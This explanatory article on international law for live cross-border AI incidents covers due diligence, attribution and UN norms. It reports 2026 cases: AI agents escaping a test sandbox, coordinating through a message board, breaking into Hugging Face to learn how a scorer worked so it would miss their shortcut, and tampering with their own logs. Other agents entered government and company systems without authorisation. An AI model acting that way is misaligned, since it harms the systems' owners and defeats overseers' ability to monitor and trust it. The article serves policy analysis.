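# Cross-border obligations when one country's AI system is causing harm in another

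## What is a live cross-border AI incident, and who can act on it?

A cross-border AI incident occurs when an AI system run from one country harms people, computers or institutions in another. Lawyers usually deal with such incidents afterwards, to settle who is to blame and who pays. While the harm continues, governments and companies face more urgent questions: who can stop the system, who must warn whom, and whether a country may cut the connection or remotely access a machine in another country.

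An incident is live for as long as the harm continues or could resume. Harm from an AI agent can resume even after the agent is shut off. An agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its text into commands on real computers, so it can open web pages, run programs and log in to accounts. Each further step needs another call to the model, and whoever hosts the model can refuse the call. But any password the agent has already copied still works, any program it planted still runs, and the same model, if restarted with the same fault, may cause the same harm. When a foreign company tells a government that the agent is off, the incident is still live until somebody has checked for these risks.

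"Live incident" is a working term, not a legal one. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was still asking a Security Council meeting for a common definition of an AI incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The nearest established term is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A live incident can be much more ordinary. For example, a company may have full control of a chatbot that is harming people abroad and still leave it on. The study also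 found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so two governments are unlikely to agree on a threshold for milder incidents.

### Intrusions, harmful services and scattered copies

In an intrusion, an agent run in one country breaks into or interferes with computers in another. Most of the well-known cases of 2026 are break-ins by agents. Writing for the international law blog EJIL: Talk! in 2026, the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem lists several in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*: agents from the American developer OpenAI compromised the AI company Hugging Face, took over a German website and hacked an Australian government site.

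A harmful service runs on servers abroad and causes harm through its output, without breaking into any systems. For example, a chatbot might give voters in another country the wrong polling date on the eve of an election. Because users go to the service themselves, at a publicly known address, the country where they live can easily find it and can usually block it.

Scattered copies are the hardest to deal with. The same system runs on machines in many countries, under many different owners or without any owner's knowledge. Some developers publish their models' weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, for anyone to download. A criminal group might take such a model, alter it to write malware and run it on rented servers in thirty countries. An agent might also copy itself. Somani and colleagues note that people can obtain and modify open models with little oversight, which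 makes early detection difficult, and that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. An incident can also change from one kind to another. If an intruding agent installs a working copy of its model on a machine abroad, the developer can't switch that copy off, and an incident that one company could have ended becomes a problem for every country that has a copy.

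Five kinds of actor have some means of stopping a live cross-border AI incident. The developer is the organization that built the system. The source state is the one from whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the system is run, and the affected state is the one that suffers the harm. A third state is any other state that carries the system's traffic, hosts copies of the system or could help stop it. Network operators are the internet providers, backbone carriers, exchange points, cloud companies and domain name services that carry or host the traffic.

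| Who acts | Intrusion | Harmful service | Scattered copies | Rough speed, once it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stops the agent and cancels its access keys | Withdraws or repairs the service | Stops copies on its own servers only | Minutes to hours |
| Source state | Orders the developer or data centre to stop the agent | Orders the developer to withdraw the service | Acts against copies on its own soil | Hours if a law is ready, otherwise weeks |
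| Affected state | Isolates and repairs the systems under attack | Has operators block the service | Acts against copies on its own soil, asks other states about the rest | Hours at home, days or more through another government |
| Third state | Orders a host on its soil to cut off a relay server | Little, unless it hosts part of the service | Acts against copies on its own soil | Days, usually after a request |
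| Network operator | Filters known addresses, suspends a rented server | Blocks the service's name or address | Suspends hosts one at a time | Minutes to hours, with a precise target |

The speeds are estimates based on the steps each actor has to take, not measured response times. An actor may also have the means to do something without having the right or the duty to do it.

The developer can normally act fastest against an intrusion or a harmful service, and it also tends to know the most. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. It calls for governments and companies to have shutdown protocols and circuit breakers ready before a crisis. But the developer can respond only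 once it learns of the harm. The first to notice may well be a victim in another country who sees odd logins from an unfamiliar address and has no idea that an AI system is behind them.

An affected state has considerable power over its own machines but none to switch off a developer's model. Some small states want to change that. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said that it had to be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would work against a harmful service that Barbadians use. The same conversation also touched on an AI agent that hacks a bank in Barbados. The switch would probably achieve nothing there if someone in another country were running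 the agent, because Barbados would not be the customer and would have no access to cut off.

### Where is the system?

Identifying a source state requires being able to say where the system is. Suppose a company headquartered in California builds an agent whose model runs in a data centre in Ireland. A customer in Brazil opened the account and typed the instructions, and the agent works through a server it has rented in Singapore. The victim is a hospital in Kenya.

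In each place, a different government can act on a different part of the operation. American officials and courts can reach the company's managers, who can stop the agent everywhere at once. Irish authorities can act on the building and the machines in it, though the company may be able to shift the work to another data centre within minutes. The Brazilian police can question the customer, who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. Singapore can have the rented server cut off, but this protects the hospital only until the agent rents another. The hospital's technicians see only a Singaporean address, so Kenya's first message may well go to the government that is least able to end the incident.

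An incident can have more than one source state. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, companies and things, and in this example both the United States and Ireland have it over the running system. Brazil could fairly be called a source state too. Singapore looks more like a third state that only carries the traffic, unless the agent has copied itself to a server there and now runs from it.

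### Binding rules and voluntary norms

Whether any of these governments must act depends on what kind of rule applies. A binding rule comes from a treaty or from customary international law. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Customary law binds states generally, without a signature, and forms when states consistently follow a practice because they regard it as law. Custom is therefore hard to identify, and the UN's International Law Commission assigned the problem to a special rapporteur, Michael Wood, whose *Third report on identification of customary international law* appeared in 2015. States still argue, for instance, about whether custom contains a free-standing duty to respect another state's sovereignty. In an analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Van Benthem has to assume that this duty exists before turning to AI.

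A state that commits an internationally wrongful act must end the breach and make good the injury. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on its articles on state responsibility, conduct is wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of that state's international obligations, whether from a treaty or another source. Whether there must also be damage depends on the obligation. A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. In 1923 Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that its neutrality orders obliged it to keep a ship, the *Wimbledon*, out of the Kiel Canal. The court held that those orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. By the same reasoning, a source state that had a duty to stop an AI agent could not excuse itself on the ground that its parliament had never given it the power to do so.

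A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that states have endorsed without making it law. A state that ignores one invites criticism and suspicion, but it is legally responsible only if the same conduct also breaks a binding rule. The best-known ones for cyberspace come from a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed by consensus on eleven norms, lettered (a) to (k) in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The General Assembly then agreed, also by consensus, that all states should be guided by the report.

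About half of the eleven norms bear directly on a live incident. Under norm (c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of information technology. Under norm (h), they should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack, and to requests to mitigate such an attack when it comes from their own territory. Under norm (b), before drawing conclusions, they should consider all the relevant information, including how hard it is to establish who did what. Under norm (d), they should consider how best to exchange information and assist each other. Under norm (k), they should not harm other states' computer emergency response teams, whose technicians would be handling the incident.

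The other norms are more general. States should cooperate to keep information technology stable and secure (a), respect human rights online (e), refrain from damaging critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations (f), protect their own infrastructure (g) and the integrity of the supply chain (i), and encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly (j). The experts conceded that developing countries might be unable to do all this until they had the capacity.

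The norms were written with hackers and hostile governments in mind. Norm (c) refers to "internationally wrongful acts" and norm (h) to "malicious" ones. An agent that strays into a foreign database while trying to finish a harmless task doesn't fit either description well.

### Why a company's act is not normally its state's act

Attribution is the legal test for treating conduct as a state's own. A state can act only through human beings, as the international lawyer Milanovic (2020) observes, so the law needs a way to decide whose conduct counts as the state's. In cyber security, attribution also means finding out who was behind an attack. Investigators may establish within an hour that a particular company's AI agent broke into a ministry, yet be no closer to showing that the company's home state is responsible.

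The conduct of a state's organs, from the cabinet down to a local police force, counts as the state's own, even when officials exceed their powers. The conduct of private people and companies ordinarily counts only if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if they exercise governmental powers given to them by law, or if the state later adopts what they did. Being registered in a country or holding its nationality is not enough. The rule exists partly to limit a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation, and partly because private persons act on their own account. So if a developer's AI agent breaks into a foreign ministry's systems, the break-in does not count as the source state's conduct merely because the state licensed the developer. It would count if the state's intelligence service had ordered the operation.

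According to EJIL: Talk!, the agent incidents of 2026 have so far been between companies, or between companies and governments. Van Benthem expects that incidents between states may be next, for example if a state's defensive AI system mounts an operation into another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Attributing the operation to the state would probably be easy, since a state organ would be running the system. The dispute would be over whether the law requires the state to have intended the interference.

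A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. If a private crowd seizes a foreign embassy, the host government is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible for failing to protect the building or regain control of it. States have a similar duty, known as due diligence, to take reasonable steps against serious harm from their territory. A source state may therefore be responsible for failing to take those steps, even when the developer acted entirely alone.

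### The missing treaty

No treaty deals specifically with live AI incidents. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no procedure for stopping a system during an incident. At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk (allAfrica). He wants the framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Speaking to the Security Council the next day, he asked for credible and independent oversight to back it (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

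Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much before a crisis. They say the United States and China put national advantage first, and most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. They therefore recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks now, so that states can adopt them quickly once a crisis has made them more willing to agree.

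In the meantime, the answers have to come from general law and from analogy, which carries less weight. The general law of state responsibility applies to harm done with AI, although it was not written with AI in mind. The treaties on nuclear accidents and the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report and respond to outbreaks of disease, do not apply to a software agent merely because its effects cross borders, so a government that kept quiet about one would not breach them by its silence alone. They are useful as models because they set out who must warn whom, how soon, and what neighbouring countries may do at the border.

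## What happened when AI agents broke into foreign systems in 2026?

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website. It was the first known case of an agent hacking a government site, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). About three weeks later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both cases are well documented. Australia's government tabled its emails and text messages about the first in parliament, and OpenAI let outside researchers read transcripts of its agents' actions in the second.

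### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also kept a public web portal with statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, which many researchers used. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal OpenAI agent and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of correspondence, which the government services minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled on 23 November at a senator's request. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another federal body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June.

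The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. By OpenAI's account, it read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted any data, or set up a way to return. OpenAI was assessing its own agent, but the government's first statements agreed. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he told reporters that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, though investigations were continuing.

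Reports disagree about the date. Albanese gave 18 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch. The time difference probably explains this, since the early morning of 19 June in Canberra is still 18 June in California. An Associated Press story, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), has the prime minister saying 18 July. The month appears to be a mistake, since SBS News quotes him as saying June and OpenAI's apology also says June. The timeline from the tabled documents is the safest to follow because it gives the hour as well as the day and fits both of those statements. A July date would mean that OpenAI took less than eight weeks to tell Australia, when it took almost twelve.

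| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
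| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. For up to 54 of those 83 days, it did not know what its agent had done. The company found the breach only because a second incident, the Hugging Face attack in July, prompted it to review old activity across billions of training and evaluation runs.

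For the other 29 days, at least, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. That reason has some merit, since a vague warning can send a security team looking in the wrong place. But Services Australia did not need to know why the agent had broken in before closing the hole it had used. The hole was still open in mid-September, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. The incident therefore went unresolved for almost three months, and for most of that time nobody in Australia had reason to act.

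### Two weeks in Canberra

Bot Mutiny, drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that a five-paragraph email from OpenAI, signed off "Best", reached Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. It went to an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They missed the email on Thursday and found it on Friday afternoon, thirty-five and a half hours after OpenAI had sent it.

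OpenAI said in its email that a model had got into the server, but it described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one. The agency began technical checks on the Monday. That day its chief information security officer warned other executives of "a potential vulnerability", a phrase that gave no indication that a foreign company's AI had already been inside. Staff began repairs while they were still checking the report, worked on it overnight, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September with help from the agency's penetration testers, who attack systems on purpose to find weaknesses. The same day, according to Bot Mutiny, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

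It took longer for anyone to see that this was more than a technical problem. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until nine days after the email. In its first message, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams and hand over evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted the company for details twelve days later, on 22 September. Gallagher said that until the technical briefing that day, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing.

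The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* later found that official procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy or for relations with OpenAI. The review also judged the timing and manner of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

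OpenAI had at least one chance to disclose the breach in person rather than by email. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach.

The tabled messages show that by the time the news reached ministers' offices, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Albanese announced it from New York after a phone call with Altman, who was also there for the UN General Assembly. Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable.

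### What Australia did about it

The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, partly to find out which other government systems the agents had entered. Early reports put the number at four. By the time OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had reached non-public data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

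Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, and to make sure several parts of a government were told. It had done the opposite in August. Kwon also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

It is unclear whether the police will become involved. Albanese said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described law enforcement action as a possibility. In October the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law. Prosecution would be difficult because computer crime laws generally require that a person intended to gain access, and Marles had publicly described the intrusion as unintended. He compared the data to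 something behind a fairly low fence, which the agent had climbed without being asked.

The incident also led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for AI safety legislation, which the government plans for 2027. The department's review recommended that ministers consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. At the October hearing, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic said they would welcome such a requirement.

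OpenAI apologised on 28 September, American time. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. It promised to provide money for Australia's cyber defences and to set up its own local response taskforce.

These were all domestic measures or dealings with the company. Australia had little power over a developer whose staff, managers and machines were mostly elsewhere. The review implied this in one of its recommendations, which was to keep encouraging the leading AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" with them.

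### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which their creators suspected nobody could solve. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But the agents found a way to pass messages to one another through a file-sharing system. They then found a way out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

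Early accounts said the agents had stolen the answers to the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that they had taken information from Hugging Face that helped them score higher. Outside researchers who later read the transcripts concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any of the problems without solving it, and that they went into Hugging Face's systems mostly to find out how the automatic scorer judged answers, so that they could keep it from detecting this. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. This matters for reconstructing a live incident because a developer's logs are usually the best record of what an agent did, and a foreign government would normally have to rely on them.

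The researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. They sent about 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's log of the intruders' actions contained more than 17,000 events. Ninety-five per cent of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released and has since shut down.

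These figures are good evidence of a large attack, but they do not measure all of it. They cover 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI set for the investigation. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the activity began weeks earlier and continued well afterwards. Three researchers had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. They had to hand much of the reading to one of OpenAI's models, which had taken part in the incident. They had no access to the unreleased model. No government appointed them or decided what they could see.

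### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff had the first clues, but nobody connected them. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and, in some cases, reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a second team following up an automatic alert found more similar activity. On 5 July, the message board broke down and set off a security incident inside the company. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend.

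Hugging Face recognised the intrusion as an attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, with help from its own AI monitoring. Its engineers closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They could tell from the speed and pattern of the work that an autonomous agent was behind it, but not whose agent it was. The notice refers to an "attacker" and raises two possibilities, that somebody had tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or that somebody was running a freely downloadable one. It does not mention the possibility that the agents belonged to a well-known developer that did not know what they were doing.

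Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement (the local police, according to Booth) but could not name a suspect. Police in that position have a list of rented servers but don't know which company to contact or which country that company is in.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Two days later one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents had carried out the attack. It announced this the next day, although Booth notes that no law required it to. OpenAI had made the connection twelve days after the main attack began and four days after Hugging Face published its notice.

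Hugging Face had another difficulty that national response teams could easily face. Its engineers first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody planning one. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

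It is debatable how far the attack on Hugging Face was an international incident. The company has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, and the answer depends on where the affected machines were and whose data they held. The Medicare case was clearly international. The Hugging Face case is still useful evidence about how long it takes to notice an attack, because the victim was a technology company with good monitoring and specialists on hand. A small ministry or a regional hospital would probably have taken longer.

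### Intrusions by other companies' models

Models from developers other than OpenAI also broke into outside systems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported several more. It is unclear how many of these incidents crossed a border, because that depends on where each victim's computers were. The incident most likely to have had effects abroad is one of Anthropic's, in which a model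 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where people in any country could have downloaded it. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

### Warnings came from companies

By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It has probably sent more such cross-border warnings than any government. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day. Only OpenAI could have done this, because foreign governments have no access to those records. A smaller developer might not be able to afford a similar search.

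The Medicare timeline shows no warning from the US government up to 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the flaw. The only message from abroad in those entries is OpenAI's email. The US government could hardly have warned Australia unless OpenAI had told it first or it had its own way to see what the company's agents were doing. Australia dealt with OpenAI directly, first through a public inbox and then through phone calls between the prime minister and the company's chief executive. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Australia would have had no reason to make inquiries and would not have known whom to contact.

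That is a problem for any rule that requires the affected state to act first. The UN norm on requests for help, for example, applies once a state asks. Australia could not have asked in June, July or August, because it had not noticed anything. Hugging Face noticed quickly and knew that it was dealing with an AI, but it did not know which country to approach. Only the developer had the information needed to put either of them in touch with the right people, and even the developer did not have it at first.

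The known harm was small in both cases. The Medicare data was, in Marles's words, "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though it had to replace credentials and rebuild machines. Much of this was luck, because the agents were searching for spending figures and the workings of a test scorer, and they stopped at the systems that held them. Kwon told the committee that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated". An agent with a more destructive task could have used the same flaw, and it would have had 83 days before anyone warned the server's operators.

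## What must the state where the system is run do to stop the harm?

Australia raised the Medicare breach with OpenAI rather than with the United States government. Whether the United States owed Australia anything depends on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm from its territory. A government that tries properly and fails has still met this duty. The duty developed from disputes unrelated to computers, and states still disagree about whether it applies to harm caused through them.

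### A smelter and a minefield

In the 1930s a Canadian company smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. Sulphur dioxide from its stacks drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. Canada agreed in 1935 to pay $350,000 for the damage done before 1932, and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to a tribunal. In its final award of 1941, which the UN later published as UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), the tribunal held that a state may not injure its neighbour with fumes from its territory, or let anybody else do so. This rule applied only if the injury was serious and the evidence for it was clear and convincing.

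The smelter was private, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for how it was run. This precedent is weaker than it looks because Canada had already accepted responsibility in the 1935 agreement and did not dispute the general principle. The tribunal also knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it drew on US Supreme Court rulings in disputes between American states. After scientists had spent more than two years tracking the gas with recorders, balloons and aircraft, the tribunal let the smelter keep operating under permanent controls.

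The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case* (1949) arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. By Britain's count, 44 men died and 42 were injured. The Court held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5 according to its own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), because it concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court never learned who had laid the mines, and it found no proof that Albania had laid them or helped anyone else to. It relied partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

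Most of the argument was about what Albania knew. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they lay in waters it controlled. But it accepted that a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state's borders, so it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided this left no reasonable doubt. The evidence was strong. Albania had been watching the channel so closely that it had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the whole field would have taken at least two hours. The Court sent naval experts to the coast, and from one of the Albanian lookout posts they could see and hear a blacked-out boat on a moonless night.

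The judges also considered what Albania could have done if the mines had been laid only the night before. A general notice to all shipping might have been impossible, but Albania's lookouts had reported the British ships at about one in the afternoon, and the coastal authorities could still have warned those ships. So a government that learns of a danger late may be able to do less, but it must still take the steps that remain.

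### The 2001 articles and "physical consequences"

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles with a commentary, gives the fullest account of what diligence involves. States have not turned the articles into a treaty (the Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists none), so they bind states only where they restate customary international law. Article 3 would require the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across a border, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles deal mainly with the period before anything has gone wrong, when a government is deciding whether to license a dangerous activity and on what terms.

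They also apply only to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to keep the subject manageable, and in particular to exclude damage that one country's monetary or economic policy may do to another. Under the commentary, the harm has to follow from the physical nature of the activity, through the laws of nature, and not from someone's later decision. A weapons depot near a border qualifies because it might blow up, not because the government might one day fire the weapons.

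Software fits this requirement poorly. An agent that copies files from a foreign database has no noticeable physical effect. Even an agent that opens the valves of a foreign chemical plant is a doubtful case, because the physical damage would come from the commands the agent sent, not from any physical property of the computers it ran on.

In *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter on due diligence and AI, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that the limit was practical and that the customary rule behind the articles is wider. They point to cases in which states have treated lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear accidents and the cost of relocating people as harm. These examples are rather weak evidence, since a fear of radiation still starts with something physical. Coco and Dias also quote a former special rapporteur of the Commission, who wrote that it had never intended to confine the topic to ecology,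 but the same sentence then refers to "activities involving the physical uses of territory". The articles are therefore more useful as a guide to what a careful government does than as proof that it owes a duty over software.

### The elements of the duty

Lawyers usually treat the *Corfu Channel* duty and the no-harm principle, which comes from *Trail Smelter* and the 2001 articles, as versions of the same duty. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) shows that the two differ in ways that could decide a case.

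| Element | *Corfu Channel* duty | No-harm duty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An act contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm to people, property or the environment, even from a lawful activity |
| Link | The act starts in the state's territory or passes through it | The activity is in the state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, and the harm crosses a border |
| Knowledge | The state knew of the act, or should have | The state knew of the risk, or should have |
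| Capacity | The state could have done something about it | The same |
| Reasonable steps | Best efforts to prevent or halt the act | Best efforts to prevent the harm or reduce the risk |

In the Commission's commentary, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. The threshold also depends on probability, so a small chance of a disaster can be enough. *Corfu Channel* has no such threshold, but much minor harm falls outside it because it infringes no right of the other state. Coco and de Souza Dias give the example of briefly defacing an unimportant government website. It is disputed whether merely copying a government's data infringes its rights, which matters a good deal for AI agents because they often do this.

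Tying the duty to territory can be difficult when an operation is spread over several countries. Where jurisdictions compete, the Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place. For the Californian company's agent in the Irish data centre, that would be Ireland, not the United States. Where jurisdictions only overlap, each state must comply, and the states must act jointly when appropriate. Coco and de Souza Dias extend the *Corfu Channel* duty to states that only carry the traffic, once those states know about the act and can do something about it, but other scholars disagree.

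A state does not have to do the impossible, and the Commission expects more of a rich country with well-developed institutions than of a poor one. But every state must have some minimum of laws and staff, or it could escape the duty by never equipping itself to act. A tribunal dealt with this excuse in 1872, in an arbitration over warships, including the *Alabama*, that British shipyards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that Britain was overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws.

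Even the moment of breach is unsettled. Under *Corfu Channel*, a state breaches the duty when the act takes place and the state has not made a proper effort to stop it. Coco and de Souza Dias think a state breaches the no-harm rule only later, if it fails to compensate the victim. The Commission's commentary appears to go further, because under it a failure to prevent the harm could itself make the state responsible. The timing matters because an affected state generally cannot take countermeasures until there has been a breach. On the compensation view, that state cannot use countermeasures to enforce the no-harm principle while the system is still running.

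### Does the duty apply in cyberspace?

The *Corfu Channel* idea reappears in norm (c) of the UN's 2015 list, also cited as norm 13(c), but only as a voluntary standard. Two years later, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, concluded that a binding rule already existed. Its version, Rule 6, covers operations that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences for them.

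Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty. By 2021, according to Coco and de Souza Dias, France, Finland, Estonia and the Netherlands had described it as an obligation, and ten other states, from Japan to Peru, had made similar statements. Australia had said that a state with sovereignty over the objects and activities in its territory must also ensure that nobody uses them to harm other states. In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that treats due diligence as binding. But Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had rejected or questioned a binding duty by 2021. The United States listed "cybersecurity due diligence" as an emerging norm in 2011, but in 2021 it told the UN experts that it had not found the state practice or the sense of legal obligation that a general duty would require. The American position matters more than most for AI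 because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies.

Coco and de Souza Dias think governments are arguing about the wrong thing, because no special cyber rule is needed. In their view, general international law applies to any new technology unless states agree to exempt it, and they have not exempted computers. A "patchwork" of older duties therefore already applies: the *Corfu Channel* rule, the no-harm principle, the duty to protect human rights, and the duties to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict and protect civilians from attack. These duties differ in what they demand, but each requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent, stop or redress some kind of harm.

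One objection is that states chose the word "voluntary" on purpose. If they had believed that *Corfu Channel* already covered hacking, they would hardly have needed a non-binding norm to the same effect. In their longer report, *Cyber due diligence in international law*, Dias and Coco reply that policy recommendations do not replace established legal rules. That is a fair answer for *Corfu Channel*, because the Court described the obligation as one that every state has and did not confine it to the sea. It is less convincing for the no-harm principle, which developed almost entirely in disputes over pollution and other physical hazards.

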